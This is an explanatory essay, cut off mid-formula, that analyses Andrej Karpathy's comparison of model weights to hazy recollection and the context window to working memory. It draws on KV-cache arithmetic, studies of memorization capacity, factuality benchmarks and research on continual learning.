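# Karpathy's analogy: model weights as hazy recollection, the context window as working memory

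## Karpathy's claim and the arithmetic behind it

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, draw on two stores of information when they answer a question. The first is the model's weights, a set of numbers fixed by training. The second is the context window, which holds the text the model is currently processing: the question, any documents the user has pasted in, and the answer so far. Andrej Karpathy likens the weights to a hazy recollection of something read long ago, and the context window to working memory, the small amount of information a person can hold in mind and work with at one time.

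Karpathy is a Slovak-Canadian AI researcher who helped found OpenAI, directed AI at Tesla from 2017 to 2022, and has a large following for his teaching on how these models work. In May 2026 he joined Anthropic, the company that makes Claude.

### The two stores

A language model is a neural network, a long chain of multiplications and additions whose result depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights, or parameters. Developers set most of what matters in the weights during pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Software splits a vast body of text into tokens, which are usually words or parts of words, and the network predicts each token from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm called gradient descent adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have made the right tokens more probable. What the model retains about the French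 Revolution, for example, is a by-product of many small adjustments to weights that also serve every other subject, not a set of facts stored at particular addresses. Further stages of training turn this text predictor into an assistant, after which the weights normally stay fixed while people use the model.

The context window is the text a model can take into account at one time. Older networks read text word by word and carried forward a running summary called the hidden state. Google's researchers dropped the hidden state in the transformer, the design nearly all language models now use. Understanding AI's *Why large language models struggle with long contexts* explains that the transformer relies on attention, a mechanism that scans the previous words for relevant context.

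In more detail, the network computes three lists of numbers for each token: a query, a key and a value. To process the newest token, it compares that token's query *q* with the key *k* of every token so far, turns the resulting scores into shares that add up to one, and blends the values *v* in those proportions:

$$a_i = \frac{e^{q \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_j e^{q \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}, \qquad \text{output} = \sum_i a_i v_i$$

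Here *d* is the length of the lists. A token whose key matches the query well gets a large share, so its value dominates the blend. The network repeats this calculation in parallel units called heads, across many layers. The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change as the text grows, so the software stores them in the KV cache instead of recomputing them at each step. The cache grows with every token, while the weights stay the same size.

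### The claim and its earlier versions

Karpathy made the comparison most prominently in an interview that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published as *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* on 17 October 2025. Patel had asked why a model seems to be really learning when it works with text in its context, but not during pretraining. Karpathy replied that a network keeps "only a hazy recollection" of its training data, because training squeezes 15 trillion tokens into its weights. He said the tokens in the context window, by contrast, build up the KV cache and remain "very directly accessible to the neural net".

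Karpathy's example was a book by Nick Lane, a biochemist who writes popular science. A model asked what happens in the book will often give a roughly correct answer. If the user first pastes in the full chapter, the answers get much better.

Karpathy's analogy combines two claims. The first is that the weights are too small to store everything the model read, so they compress it. The second is that attention can directly access any token in the context. These claims support each other, but a flaw in the first would not invalidate the second.

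Karpathy had used both halves of the comparison before the podcast. In a 2023 talk at Microsoft's Build conference, he described the context window as a working memory of limited size that the model can recall perfectly. That December, he used the other half to explain hallucination, the tendency of models to state falsehoods fluently. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced, Karpathy called language models "dream machines". In his account, a prompt starts the dream, and the model's "hazy recollection of its training documents" usually leads it somewhere useful. On that view, the same process produces both correct answers from the weights and invented ones.

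Karpathy gave the fullest version of the analogy in February 2025, in the three-and-a-half-hour video lecture *Deep dive into LLMs like ChatGPT*. He now described knowledge in the weights as a "vague recollection" of something read a month ago, and the context window as working memory. To illustrate this vagueness, he questioned a small model, Mistral 7B, about the ice hockey goalkeeper Dominik Hasek. The model correctly named one of Hasek's teams three times in a row. But when asked how many Stanley Cups Hasek had won (two), it answered four on one attempt and none on another. Karpathy also said that a model can summarize the first chapter of *Pride and Prejudice* from its weights, because the novel and discussions of it appear many times in its training data. He expected a better summary with the chapter pasted in, just as a person would write a better one after rereading it.

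In the lecture, Karpathy added that a model recalls what appeared often in its training data better than what appeared rarely, a qualification missing from the podcast version. By October, he was comparing knowledge in the weights to something read a year ago rather than a month ago. He was also describing the context window as directly accessible memory, which is much easier to defend than the "perfect" memory he described in 2023.

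The analogy seems slightly at odds with Karpathy's earlier remark in the interview that he is very careful with analogies to animals. He argued that evolution gives animals a huge amount of built-in hardware, while developers train models to imitate text that people have put on the internet. He calls the resulting models ghosts. Yet he described the memory comparison as "very powerful". The two positions are compatible if his caution is about how brains and models come into being and the analogy is only about how they behave. Karpathy finds the resemblance surprising because nobody was trying to build a human brain.

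### Patel's ratio

Patel did the arithmetic in the exchange. Karpathy replied, "I kind of agree," and went on to the compression argument without repeating the number.

Patel's example was Llama 3 70B, a 70-billion-weight model that Meta released in 2024. He asked how much the model stores for each token it reads, first in training and then in its context. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. At the usual 16 bits per weight, the model occupies 70 billion × 16 = 1.12 trillion bits. Dividing that by 15 trillion training tokens gives about 0.07 bits per token.

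The size of the cache depends on the architecture, which Meta's Llama Team (2024), in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, set out in full. The 70B model has 80 layers. Each layer has 64 attention heads, which share 8 sets of keys and values, and each key or value is a list of 8,192 ÷ 64 = 128 numbers. With one key and one value per set, and two bytes per number, each token of context adds

80 × 8 × 128 × 2 × 2 bytes = 327,680 bytes,

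or 320 kilobytes. That is 2.6 million bits, about 35 million times the 0.07 bits on the training side. Patel's sum is correct, and the published design bears out every factor in it.

Karpathy offered the figure as a difference in how much information the model assimilates per token, and wondered whether it was relevant. But the figure compares storage space, which is not the same as the amount of information assimilated.

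Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so identifying one takes at most log₂ 128,000 ≈ 17 bits. The software computes the cache, 2.6 million bits per token, from the text using the weights. Given the weights, the cache therefore cannot contain more information than the text does. Meta extended the context window to 128,000 tokens, which is about half a megabyte of English text at the Llama Team's figure of 3.94 characters per token. The cache for that text takes up some 43 gigabytes, nearly a third as much space as the weights.

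Patel's ratio also depends on engineering choices unrelated to learning. The Llama Team let the 64 heads share 8 sets of keys and values partly to make the cache smaller. If each head had its own set, the cache for the same text would be eight times as large and the ratio would be 280 million.

The cache also depends on the weights, which determine every key and value in it. The entry for the word "Paris" reflects what training left in the weights about Paris. Much of the cache's bulk is knowledge from training, converted to a new form and applied to the current text.

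Patel's figure still has some use, because counting bits of information ignores the work of deriving things. A proof adds no information to its axioms, but it is still useful to have it written out. Similarly, the cache holds the results of a lot of computation on each token, ready for the next step, and its size gives some idea of how much working space the model has. But that size reflects how convenient the information is to use, and is a poor measure of how much the model has learned from a token.

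### The sum with measured capacity

The training side also needs a correction, because a weight stored in 16 bits holds less than 16 bits of knowledge. Several groups have measured the actual amount.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues define memorization by compression in *How much do language models memorize?* (2025). A model has memorized a string to the extent that someone who has the model can write the string down in fewer bits. They trained small models on random strings of 64 tokens, each drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so that every string contained exactly 64 × 11 = 704 bits and the models had no patterns to learn, only the strings themselves. As they enlarged the dataset, the total number of bits memorized rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. Doubling the precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight, so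 most of the added bits stored no extra data.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, used data closer to ordinary knowledge by inventing biographies of up to 20 million people. Each biography included details such as birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, and contained about 47.6 bits of information apart from the name. Models stored about 2 bits per weight after training on each fact 1,000 times, and about 1 bit after 100 times. The study counted knowledge that a model could produce in answer to a question, which is a stricter and more useful test than recitation.

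*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) summarises these two results as a range of 2 to 4 bits per weight, but the constant is less settled than that range suggests. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed the method of Morris and colleagues with random labels and a different family of small transformers, and found 0.78 bits per weight.

At 3.6 bits per weight, Llama 3 70B would hold 252 billion bits, or 0.017 bits for each training token. A token in the context can hold at most 17 bits, about a thousand times as much. That ratio rises to about 1,800 at 2 bits per weight and about 4,600 at 0.78. Counting the token at 17 bits shrinks Patel's ratio by a factor of 150,000, while counting the weights at their measured capacity increases it by a factor of between 4 and 20.

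The same sum for all three sizes of Llama 3, at 3.6 bits per weight, gives the following.

| Model | Weight storage per training token | Cache per context token | Patel's ratio | Corrected ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.009 bits | 128 KB | 123 million | 8,900 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.07 bits | 320 KB | 35 million | 1,000 |
| Llama 3 405B | 0.42 bits | 504 KB | 10 million | 180 |

The corrected gap shrinks almost fiftyfold from the smallest model to the largest, since Meta trained all of them on about the same amount of text. Patel's ratio shrinks only twelvefold, because larger models also have larger caches. If the compression argument is right, a large model's recollection should be noticeably less hazy than that of a small model trained on the same documents.

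These figures are rough. Morris and colleagues measured capacity on models of 100,000 to 20 million weights, and Allen-Zhu and Li worked with models of up to half a billion, so applying either constant to 70 billion weights is a long extrapolation. The figure of 17 bits per token is also too high, because it assumes that every token in the vocabulary is equally likely at every point, when most words in a sentence are fairly predictable from the ones before. If the average token carries 4 bits, or about one bit per character, the gap for the 70B model falls to between 240 and 430, using the two higher estimates of capacity. However, a model may not fill its weights with facts, which would widen the gap. The true gap is probably in the hundreds or thousands, which would make 35 million too high as a measure of learning by at least a factor of several thousand.

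### Is the compression dramatic?

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, questioned the compression argument. He objected that most training tokens carry little information or nothing new. The ratio of 70 billion weights to 15 trillion tokens is about half a percent, which he thought could be considered rather a lot.

He mistakenly treated 320 kilobytes as the size of the whole cache when he said that fitting all of the training text into it would take far more compression. The cache grows by 320 kilobytes with each token, so a cache for the whole training set would take up about 5 billion gigabytes.

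The main objection is sound, though, and the capacity experiments support it. Allen-Zhu and Li suppose that a single pass through a large crawl of the web might present the fact that Washington is the capital of the United States a million times. Those repetitions would take up many millions of tokens but contain only one small fact. The Llama Team removed duplicate pages, near-duplicate documents and lines that recurred too often, but this does not remove the same fact in different words. Dividing the capacity of the weights by the number of tokens therefore makes the model look more forgetful than it is. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and all English-language textbooks together contain under 14 billion bits of knowledge, less than a model with 7 billion weights could hold. At the same rate, the 70B model could hold ten times as much as the 7-billion-weight model.

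However, a training set full of low-value text can blur a model's recollection of the valuable text. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed seven parts junk with one part useful text, with 100 exposures to each useful fact, the models stored a twentieth as much useful knowledge as they did without the junk. Marking the useful passages with a special token, much as a web address marks a page from Wikipedia, cut the loss to a factor of two. The size of the loss therefore depends on whether the model can tell useful text from junk.

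Mowshowitz accepted the practical point that a model answers questions about a text more precisely when it has the full text in its context. He noted that the same is true of people when asked about details that mostly do not matter. This is close to Karpathy's claim.

The compression claim holds only in a fairly modest form. The weights cannot hold everything in the training text, so training has to favour some of it. Morris and colleagues saw this when they moved from random strings to real text. Small models memorized individual passages until their capacity was full, and as the dataset grew further, they retained less about particular passages and more about general patterns. This fits Karpathy's picture of answers that are right in outline and unreliable in detail. But not everything in the weights is hazy, since models reproduce common facts reliably and can recite some much-repeated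 passages word for word.

Limited capacity cannot fully explain the hazy recollection, even in the Nick Lane example. A chapter of 8,000 tokens contains at most 136,000 bits, less than a millionth of what Llama 3 70B could hold at 3.6 bits per weight. The problem is that a passage that appears only once or twice among 15 trillion tokens gets very little of the pretraining.

In his own answer to Patel's question, Mowshowitz similarly attributed the difference between the two kinds of learning to sample efficiency, meaning how many examples a learner needs. The exposure counts in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments support this, although they come from small models trained close to their capacity, and a large model with spare capacity may need fewer repetitions. Text in the context needs no repetition, because the model computes keys and values for each token in a single reading and can use them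 from then on through attention, whatever the size of the cache.

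## Experiments comparing facts in the weights with facts in the context

Karpathy's example of the Nick Lane book implies that a model should answer better with the source in its context than from its weights alone. Google's FACTS benchmark suite, a set of standard tests of factual accuracy, comes close to testing this because it scores the two kinds of answer separately.

### Answering from memory and from a source

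*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models in December 2025. Its Parametric part has 2,104 short questions, such as who played the harmonica on the theme of *The Rockford Files*, which models must answer from their weights. Every answer appears in Wikipedia, which developers almost certainly include in training. In the Grounding part, the model receives a document of up to 32,000 tokens and is told to write a long answer using only that document. In the Search part, the model can query the web, and the software adds the results to its context. Six of the models scored as follows.

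| Model | From memory (Parametric) | From a document (Grounding) | With web search (Search) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 69.0% | 83.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2% | 74.2% | 63.9% |
| o3 | 57.1% | 36.2% | 74.8% |
| GPT-5 | 55.8% | 69.6% | 77.7% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 30.6% | 62.1% | 73.2% |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0% | 58.3% | 67.9% |

Eleven of the 15 models scored higher with a document than from memory. All 15 scored higher with search, even though many of the search questions require a model to combine several facts. These results are roughly what Karpathy's analogy predicts, but the four models that did not score higher with a document include Gemini 3 Pro, the best model overall.

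The comparison is loose because each part has its own questions and scoring. To keep Parametric hard, the researchers removed every question that any of five open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) had answered correctly. On Grounding, an answer fails if it contains a single unsupported claim. Some Parametric scores are also lower because models decline to answer rather than guess. GPT-5 mini declined to answer 68% of the Parametric questions and got about half of the others right.

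Successive models from one developer make a better comparison. Accuracy from memory rose by 13 points between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, while accuracy from a document fell by 5. Google DeepMind (2025) reported a similar gain, from 54.5% to 72.1%, on SimpleQA Verified, another test of memory. The advantage of a supplied document therefore varies between models, and recall from the weights was improving quickly.

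### Exact memories

Later in his interview with Patel, Karpathy said that models are extremely good at memorization. This is compatible with his description of the weights as a hazy recollection if models memorize a few texts closely and remember most only vaguely. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues found this pattern in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), which tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection that several developers used for training.

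They moved through each book ten characters at a time, taking a 100-token passage at each step. They gave the model the first 50 tokens and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They counted a passage as memorized if that probability was at least 0.1%. To reach that threshold, a model must give the right token a probability of about 87%, on average, 50 times in a row. As a check, they ran the Llama models on books published after the models' training. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, no passage came close to the threshold.

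Most of the models had memorized little or nothing of most of the books. On random passages from Books3, Llama 3.1 70B passed the test about 0.6% of the time. Yet it had memorized effectively all of George Orwell's *1984* and about 96% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. Starting from the words "Mr. and Mrs. D", it generated a nearly exact copy of the entire Harry Potter book, with a program supplying the chapter headings. Llama 3.1 70B is an update of the model in Patel's calculation, and the two models gave similar results.

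Repetition explains much of the difference between books. Websites and other documents quote popular books, so training repeatedly reinforces the same sentences. For example, the seven largest models had all memorized the same two passages from Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, and both contain lines that many web pages quote.

How much of a text a model memorizes depends on more than repetition. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized 49% of *The Alchemist*, while two models of about the same size, DeepSeek V1 67B and Qwen 2.5 72B, had memorized 4% and 6%. Those two may not have trained on the full book, but Cooper and colleagues found large gaps even for books that all the developers had probably used, and attributed them to choices in training.

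How much a model recalls also depends on the prompt. Given 50 tokens of lead-in, Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce passages covering about 12.5% of *Beloved*. Given 800 tokens, it could reproduce passages covering nearly 80%, so most of the book was in the weights even though the shorter prompts recovered little of it.

### Missing facts and failed recall

Ordinary facts follow the same pattern. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) examined whether a model answers wrongly because it never stored the fact or because it failed to retrieve it. They asked 13 models ten questions about each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia.

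To test whether a model had stored a fact, the researchers gave it the original text up to the point where the answer appears, typically about 100 words, and had it complete the sentence or answer a question about it. The model counted as knowing the fact only if it could answer four questions without that lead-in, two in the direction of the original text and two in reverse. For example, if the text says that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club, a direct question is "Where did Oasis play their first gig?" and a reverse question is "Which band played their first gig at the Boardwalk club?"

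The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but failed to recall 26% to 34% of them when they had to answer immediately. Size mattered more for storage than for recall. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts not stored fell from 85% at 1 billion weights to 23% at 27 billion, which is consistent with the capacity figures. Recall failures became more common as the models grew, because the larger models had stored more facts that they could fail to recall.

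The gap between storing a fact and recalling it was larger for rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most-visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least-visited fifth. It could recall 85% of the stored facts from the most-visited pages but only 63% of those from the least-visited pages.

The definitions explain part of the gap between storing and knowing, because a model has to pass only one of two tests to count as having stored a fact, but all four to count as knowing it. They can't explain why models do so much worse on rare facts than on popular ones, because the same definitions apply to both. A more serious limitation is that developers are especially likely to train on Wikipedia, and models may never have stored much of what appears only in more obscure sources.

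When models designed to reason did so before answering, they recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that they had stored but could not recall directly, but only 5% to 20% of the facts that they had not stored. The questions require no deduction, so Calderon and colleagues conclude that reasoning mainly helps a model recall facts it has already stored. They compare this to recovering a word on the tip of one's tongue by thinking of related things. Reasoning may help because it becomes part of the model's context and works as a longer cue, like the 800 tokens of *Beloved*.

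This complicates Karpathy's picture of compression, because the strongest models have lost little of the content of well-documented facts. Much of the haziness about these facts comes from questions that do not resemble the training text that contained them.

### The same facts learned both ways

The fairest comparison gives one model the same facts both ways. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) did this with Gemini 1.5 Flash in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, using made-up facts that could not have been in its pretraining data. They either put the facts in the model's context or fine-tuned the model on them, which means training an already trained model further so that its weights change.

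One dataset has 100 comparisons between imaginary things, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", each appearing in ten training examples with different openings. The test measures whether the model assigns a higher probability to the correct reversal, "glon are less dangerous than femp", or to the false statement "glon are more dangerous than femp". The model did noticeably better with the sentences in its context than after fine-tuning on them. When the original sentence is in the context, attention can connect both names to it, and the model can work out the reversal. Fine-tuning makes "glon" more probable after "femp are more dangerous than", but it doesn't train the model to complete sentences that start with "glon".

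The gap was much wider on a set of fictional celebrities from an earlier study by Berglund and colleagues. The training text gave a name followed by a description, such as the director of a certain film, and the test gave the description and asked for the name. The model was nearly always right with the whole dataset in its context, but almost always wrong after fine-tuning, even though guessing among the four possible names would have been right a quarter of the time. The training text also included some other celebrities whose descriptions came before their names. The fine-tuned model always preferred names it had seen after a description, whichever description it was given.

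Calderon and colleagues, by contrast, found that models recognize the right answer to a reverse question in a multiple-choice test about as well as the answer to a direct one. The results probably differ because pretraining presents real facts in many wordings and in both directions, whereas each of these celebrities appeared in only one direction.

Fine-tuning did better when the facts supported one another. Lampinen and colleagues wrote 2,200 short articles about an invented world, with nonsense words for real animals, objects and their properties. After training on these, the model could reverse some of the relations, though not as well as with the articles in its context. Neither method worked well when the articles gave only one fact about a category.

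Most of the disadvantage disappeared when the training data also stated what followed from the documents. The researchers put the documents in a model's context, had it generate rephrasings, reversals and other inferences, and added these to the training data. Fine-tuning on this larger set worked about as well as putting the facts in the context, and often better. Weights can therefore hold knowledge in a flexible form, but training on the original statements alone does not produce it.

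The study used a single model, now well out of date, and fine-tuning on a few thousand examples is very different from pretraining on trillions of tokens. It still supports Karpathy's contrast more directly than the FACTS scores do, because the facts and questions are the same in both conditions.

### When the weights and the context disagree

With the fictional celebrities, habits from training override what the prompt says. Karpathy raised a broader worry with Patel, that knowledge is probably holding models back because training gets them to rely on it too much.

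Most tests cannot show whether a model took a fact from its weights or from the context, because a correct answer could have come from either. Even the Grounding scores in FACTS do not isolate the use of outside knowledge. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the 15 models on that part, failed about a quarter of the tasks despite instructions to use only the document. But those failures also include made-up claims and evasive answers.

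*The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) hides statements, some of which contradict common knowledge, in inputs of up to a million characters and requires the model to cite the statements that support its answer. If the answer is true of the world but false according to the text, the model probably drew it from its weights.

### Finding things in a long context

Attention lets a model use any token in its context, but the model still has to pick out the relevant one. As the context grows, more tokens compete with that one for a share of the attention.

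A model can find a fact in its context more easily when the question repeats words from the text. NoLiMa, a benchmark that Modarressi and colleagues introduced in 2025, removes this overlap. In an example from *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025), a long text states that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is which character has been to Dresden. To find that sentence in its context, the model needs to know from its weights that the opera house is in Dresden.

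Small models do badly at this. In November 2026, *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* reported that Qwen2.5-7B fell from 36.7% on NoLiMa with 4,000 tokens of text to 17.2% with 32,000, and Qwen3-4B from 30.6% to 4.0%. On a more conventional question-answering task, the same models fell only from around 86% to around 76% over that range. The study also adjusted how the model encodes token positions, depending on the question. This raised Qwen2.5-7B to 29.1% at 32,000 tokens, so part of the problem is how attention finds information in the text.

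The kind of text around the answer matters as well as the amount. *UNREAL* (2026) kept the relevant passage in the context and varied the text around it. Passages that a search had picked as relevant to the question did more harm than the same number of random ones, and the gap grew with the number of passages. On another benchmark, LOFT, selected passages gave better results than the full context.

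Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, studied this interference in its simplest form. They gave the model a stream of updates to as many as 46 categories. The value for visual art, for instance, might change from Braque to Pollock to Basquiat, with updates to the other categories in between. The model then had to give the latest value for each category.

With a few updates per category, medium-sized and large models made no mistakes. As the number of updates rose to 400, accuracy fell by roughly the same number of points with each doubling. The largest models stayed fairly accurate, but nearly all the medium-sized ones fell to zero accuracy. Most wrong answers were earlier values from the same category. At the highest numbers of updates, models also gave words that had never appeared in the text.

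Length alone does not explain the decline. With the text fixed at 46 categories, Llama 4 Maverick was almost always right when the researchers asked about two of them, but its accuracy fell below 5% when they asked about all 46. Among open models, the larger ones resisted interference better, but a longer context window made no significant difference. Telling models to disregard the earlier entries barely helped, whereas people can set aside outdated information when told to.

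In these tests, which date from mid-2025, every value was in the context, but the models could not reliably tell the current one from those it had replaced. "Directly accessible" is therefore too generous a description of information in the context, though newer models may well do better.

### Comparison with human working memory

Psychologists usually put human working memory at about four chunks, each of which can be a complex idea. The largest context windows hold a million tokens or more, enough for several novels. *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (2026) gave nine models, including GPT-5.4, memory tests designed for people, and the models scored close to the maximum. To imitate a person more closely, the researchers built an agent that saves a few notes as it reads and then answers from the notes alone.

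Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025) object in *Language Models Do Not Have Human-Like Working Memory* that such tests measure the wrong thing. In the N-back test, for example, people see items one at a time and say whether the current item matches the one N steps earlier. A model has the whole list in its context and can look back at it, as a person could with a written list. Huang and colleagues therefore tested whether models can retain something that does not appear in the context.

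In their first game, the researchers asked the model to think of a number from one to ten without revealing it, and supplied a ready-made reply saying that it had. They then asked about each number 200 times, starting afresh from the same prompt each time. If a model had really chosen a number, the proportions of "yes" answers for the ten numbers should add up to one. For 11 of the 17 models they added up to less than 0.05, because the models nearly always answered no. Llama 3.1 8B came closest to one, at 0.98, ahead of much larger models.

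This result is weaker because the reply was written in advance, so the model never had a turn in which to choose. It may just have been answering a question with a false premise.

In the second game, the researchers tell the model to imagine an object, then ask it up to 250 questions about the object, such as whether it is heavier than an elephant. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 173 out of 200 games. When the researchers named the object in every question, it still contradicted itself in 158, so forgetting the object cannot have caused most of the contradictions.

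The objection to the N-back test is still sound. A context window is more like a notebook the model can consult than a few things held in mind. A model that needs to remember a choice can write it down, which puts the choice in its context.

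## Continual learning: moving experience from the context into the weights

A language model starts every session with an empty context window. In a June 2025 post, reproduced in Shawn Wang's *Andrej Karpathy on Software 3.0* (2025), Karpathy compared language models to a coworker with anterograde amnesia, a condition in which people keep their old memories but cannot form new ones. He wrote that such a coworker has only short-term memory, the context window, and never builds up expertise in the job. Researchers call the missing ability continual learning, which means lasting learning from new experience after the main training is over, without losing what was known before.

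In his October interview, Karpathy suggested that people get this ability from sleep, a phase that language models lack. During the day a person builds up something like a context window, and during sleep the brain distils some of it into its weights.

### Karpathy's remedy

Karpathy told Patel roughly what a sleep phase for a model might involve. The model would review a session, think it through at length, and write new training text (synthetic data) based on that review. Further training on this text would change the weights, and each person might have a separate set of changes.

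The synthetic data is needed because models learn poorly from raw text. During training, a model only predicts the next token of a book, whereas Karpathy uses a book as a set of prompts for his own thinking or for conversation with friends. Experiments by Lampinen and colleagues support his view, since fine-tuning on documents worked as well as putting them in the context once the training data spelled out the documents' implications.

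Karpathy suggested a LoRA for the separate changes. This method leaves a matrix of weights *W* unchanged and adds to it the product of two thin matrices, *BA*. If *W* is 2,048 by 2,048 and the short side of each thin matrix is 32, training sets only 2 × 2,048 × 32 = 131,072 numbers instead of 4.2 million. A company could therefore run one shared model and keep a small file for each customer. A LoRA has few numbers to train, but adding *BA* can change every entry in the matrix, so Karpathy's description of it as a small, sparse subset of the weights is not quite right.

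When a network trains on new material, it can lose earlier knowledge or skills, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. This happens because the network uses the same weights for many subjects, so an adjustment that helps with one can make it worse at others.

A subtler obstacle, according to Karpathy, is that a model writes much the same thing about a chapter even if a user asks ten times. He said ChatGPT has about three jokes. He calls the models "silently collapsed" because each answer looks reasonable on its own. He also warned that a model gets much worse if it trains on its own output for too long.

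Sampling explains part of the decline. If a model produces an idea 1% of the time, the chance that the idea never appears in 100 samples is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, and a model trained only on those samples may then lose it. The next round of training starts from a narrower range of ideas. Developers could reward variety, but Karpathy expected that this might lead a model to drift into rare words or a language of its own. He also thought AI companies had little reason to try, because most of what people want from models doesn't require variety.

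Mowshowitz suspected the problem was a lack of skill rather than a fundamental barrier, and said he would want to try many things. The risk of narrowing is greatest for a model that trains only on its own output. Under Karpathy's proposal, each session would also bring in material from users and documents, which should slow the narrowing.

### Notes instead of weights

In May 2025 Karpathy had proposed an alternative that leaves the weights alone, in another post that Wang reproduced. He called it "system prompt learning". A system prompt is the set of standing instructions at the start of a model's context. In his account, pretraining supplies knowledge and fine-tuning supplies habits, but people also learn by working something out and remembering it in words for next time. A model could do the same by editing its own system prompt, gradually writing itself a book on how to solve problems.

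Karpathy expected this to need less data than reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task and training reinforces whatever earned a reward. A reward is a single number, while a written review can include what went wrong and what to do instead. He left open how the editing should work and how knowledge should later move from the notes into the weights.

Patel suggested to Karpathy that none of this might need to be designed, since in-context learning emerged from pretraining without anyone building it in. If reinforcement learning covered many sessions and rewarded a model for using information from earlier ones, the model might learn to fine-tune itself or keep notes. Karpathy doubted it, because a model always restarts from the same point with an empty context window. That is a good objection to the idea that memory would emerge on its own, but it doesn't fully answer Patel's suggestion,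 because notes in an outside file survive a restart, and a model could learn from rewards to write and read them well.

### Is a long context enough?

Mowshowitz doubted that continual learning is a distinct problem. He credited Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, with the point that a user can in theory put everything in the context window, and he thought developers had barely tried to do better than that.

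Amodei made the case himself in an interview with Patel in February 2026. He said that training gives models much broader knowledge than any person has, and that in-context learning adds something like learning on the job, "but a little weaker and a little short term". He said a million tokens can amount to days of human learning. He thought training and in-context learning "may just be enough" to produce what he calls a country of geniuses in a data center, though he wasn't sure. He also said that Anthropic was working on continual learning and had a good chance of solving it in the next year or two.

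Patel's counterexample was his video editors, who spend months learning his tastes and those of his audience. He argued that programming is a special case because the code serves as a written memory. Amodei replied that this supports his own view, since a model that reads the code into its context skips the months a new employee would need. But this reply applies only where the knowledge is written down. For the editing job, Amodei expected a model to study past interviews and the history of edits, and to ask the staff questions.

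Months of such material would need a very long context. Amodei called this an engineering problem, mostly of storing the KV cache, and suggested that models trained on shorter contexts do badly on long ones. At Llama 3 70B's 320 kilobytes per token, a context of 100 million tokens would need a cache of about 33 terabytes for each user.

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed to build agents that keep learning from their own experience. "All learning is continual," Sutton said in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, and he denied that it is a special phase. This puts him at odds with both Karpathy's sleep phase and Amodei's reliance on context. According to Sequoia's summary of the interview, the two founders also call synthetic data "a big mistake". They argue that an agent must keep updating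 its approximations because the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator. Sutton considers catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". So far these are the aims of a new company, and the experiments below provide evidence for synthetic data, which counts against the founders' rejection of it.

### In-context learning as gradient descent

Some research suggests that a model already does a kind of training while it reads. When Patel said that in-context learning is not gradient descent, Karpathy only partly agreed. He recalled work in which a network learned linear regression from examples in its context, and its weights resembled the workings of gradient descent. His description matches *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (von Oswald et al., 2022).

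The core of the result is short. The context contains *N* pairs of numbers or lists, *x* and *y*, and the task is to predict *y* for a new *x*. Linear regression looks for a matrix *W* such that *Wx* is close to *y*. Starting from *W* = 0, one step of gradient descent on the squared error, with step size η, gives

$$W = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i y_i x_i^{\top}, \qquad \text{so that} \qquad Wx = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i y_i\,(x_i \cdot x).$$

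Attention can compute the same sum. If each *xᵢ* is a key, each *yᵢ* a value and the new *x* the query, attention without its exponential adds up the values, each weighted in proportion to *xᵢ · x*. For the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) and a step size of 0.4, *W* is 0.2 × (2 + 8) = 2, and the prediction for *x* = 3 is 6.

Von Oswald and colleagues built such a layer by hand, then trained small transformers on regression problems. The trained models either learned the same construction or made predictions very close to those of gradient descent, with each extra layer acting as a further step. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), Ahn and colleagues later proved that the best possible weights for this kind of task carry out one step of a refined form of gradient descent.

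Ordinary language models are far from this setting because they keep the exponential and process prose. *Learning without training* (2025) points out that studies of standard transformers have mostly used prompts of input-output pairs. Karpathy said only that something similar was possible. Even if he is right, the *W* in this account exists only while the examples are in the context. The network's weights never change, so the model still forgets the examples once they leave the context.

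### Learning new facts without losing old ones

Three days after Karpathy's interview appeared, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, reported an attempt to prevent forgetting by changing very few weights at a time. They took a model of 1.3 billion weights and replaced part of one layer with a pool of a million memory slots, of which each token uses only a handful. To teach the model a fact, they changed only the slots that the fact used heavily and other text used rarely. Each slot's score was

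$$\text{share of lookups for this fact} \times \log\frac{1001}{n+1},$$

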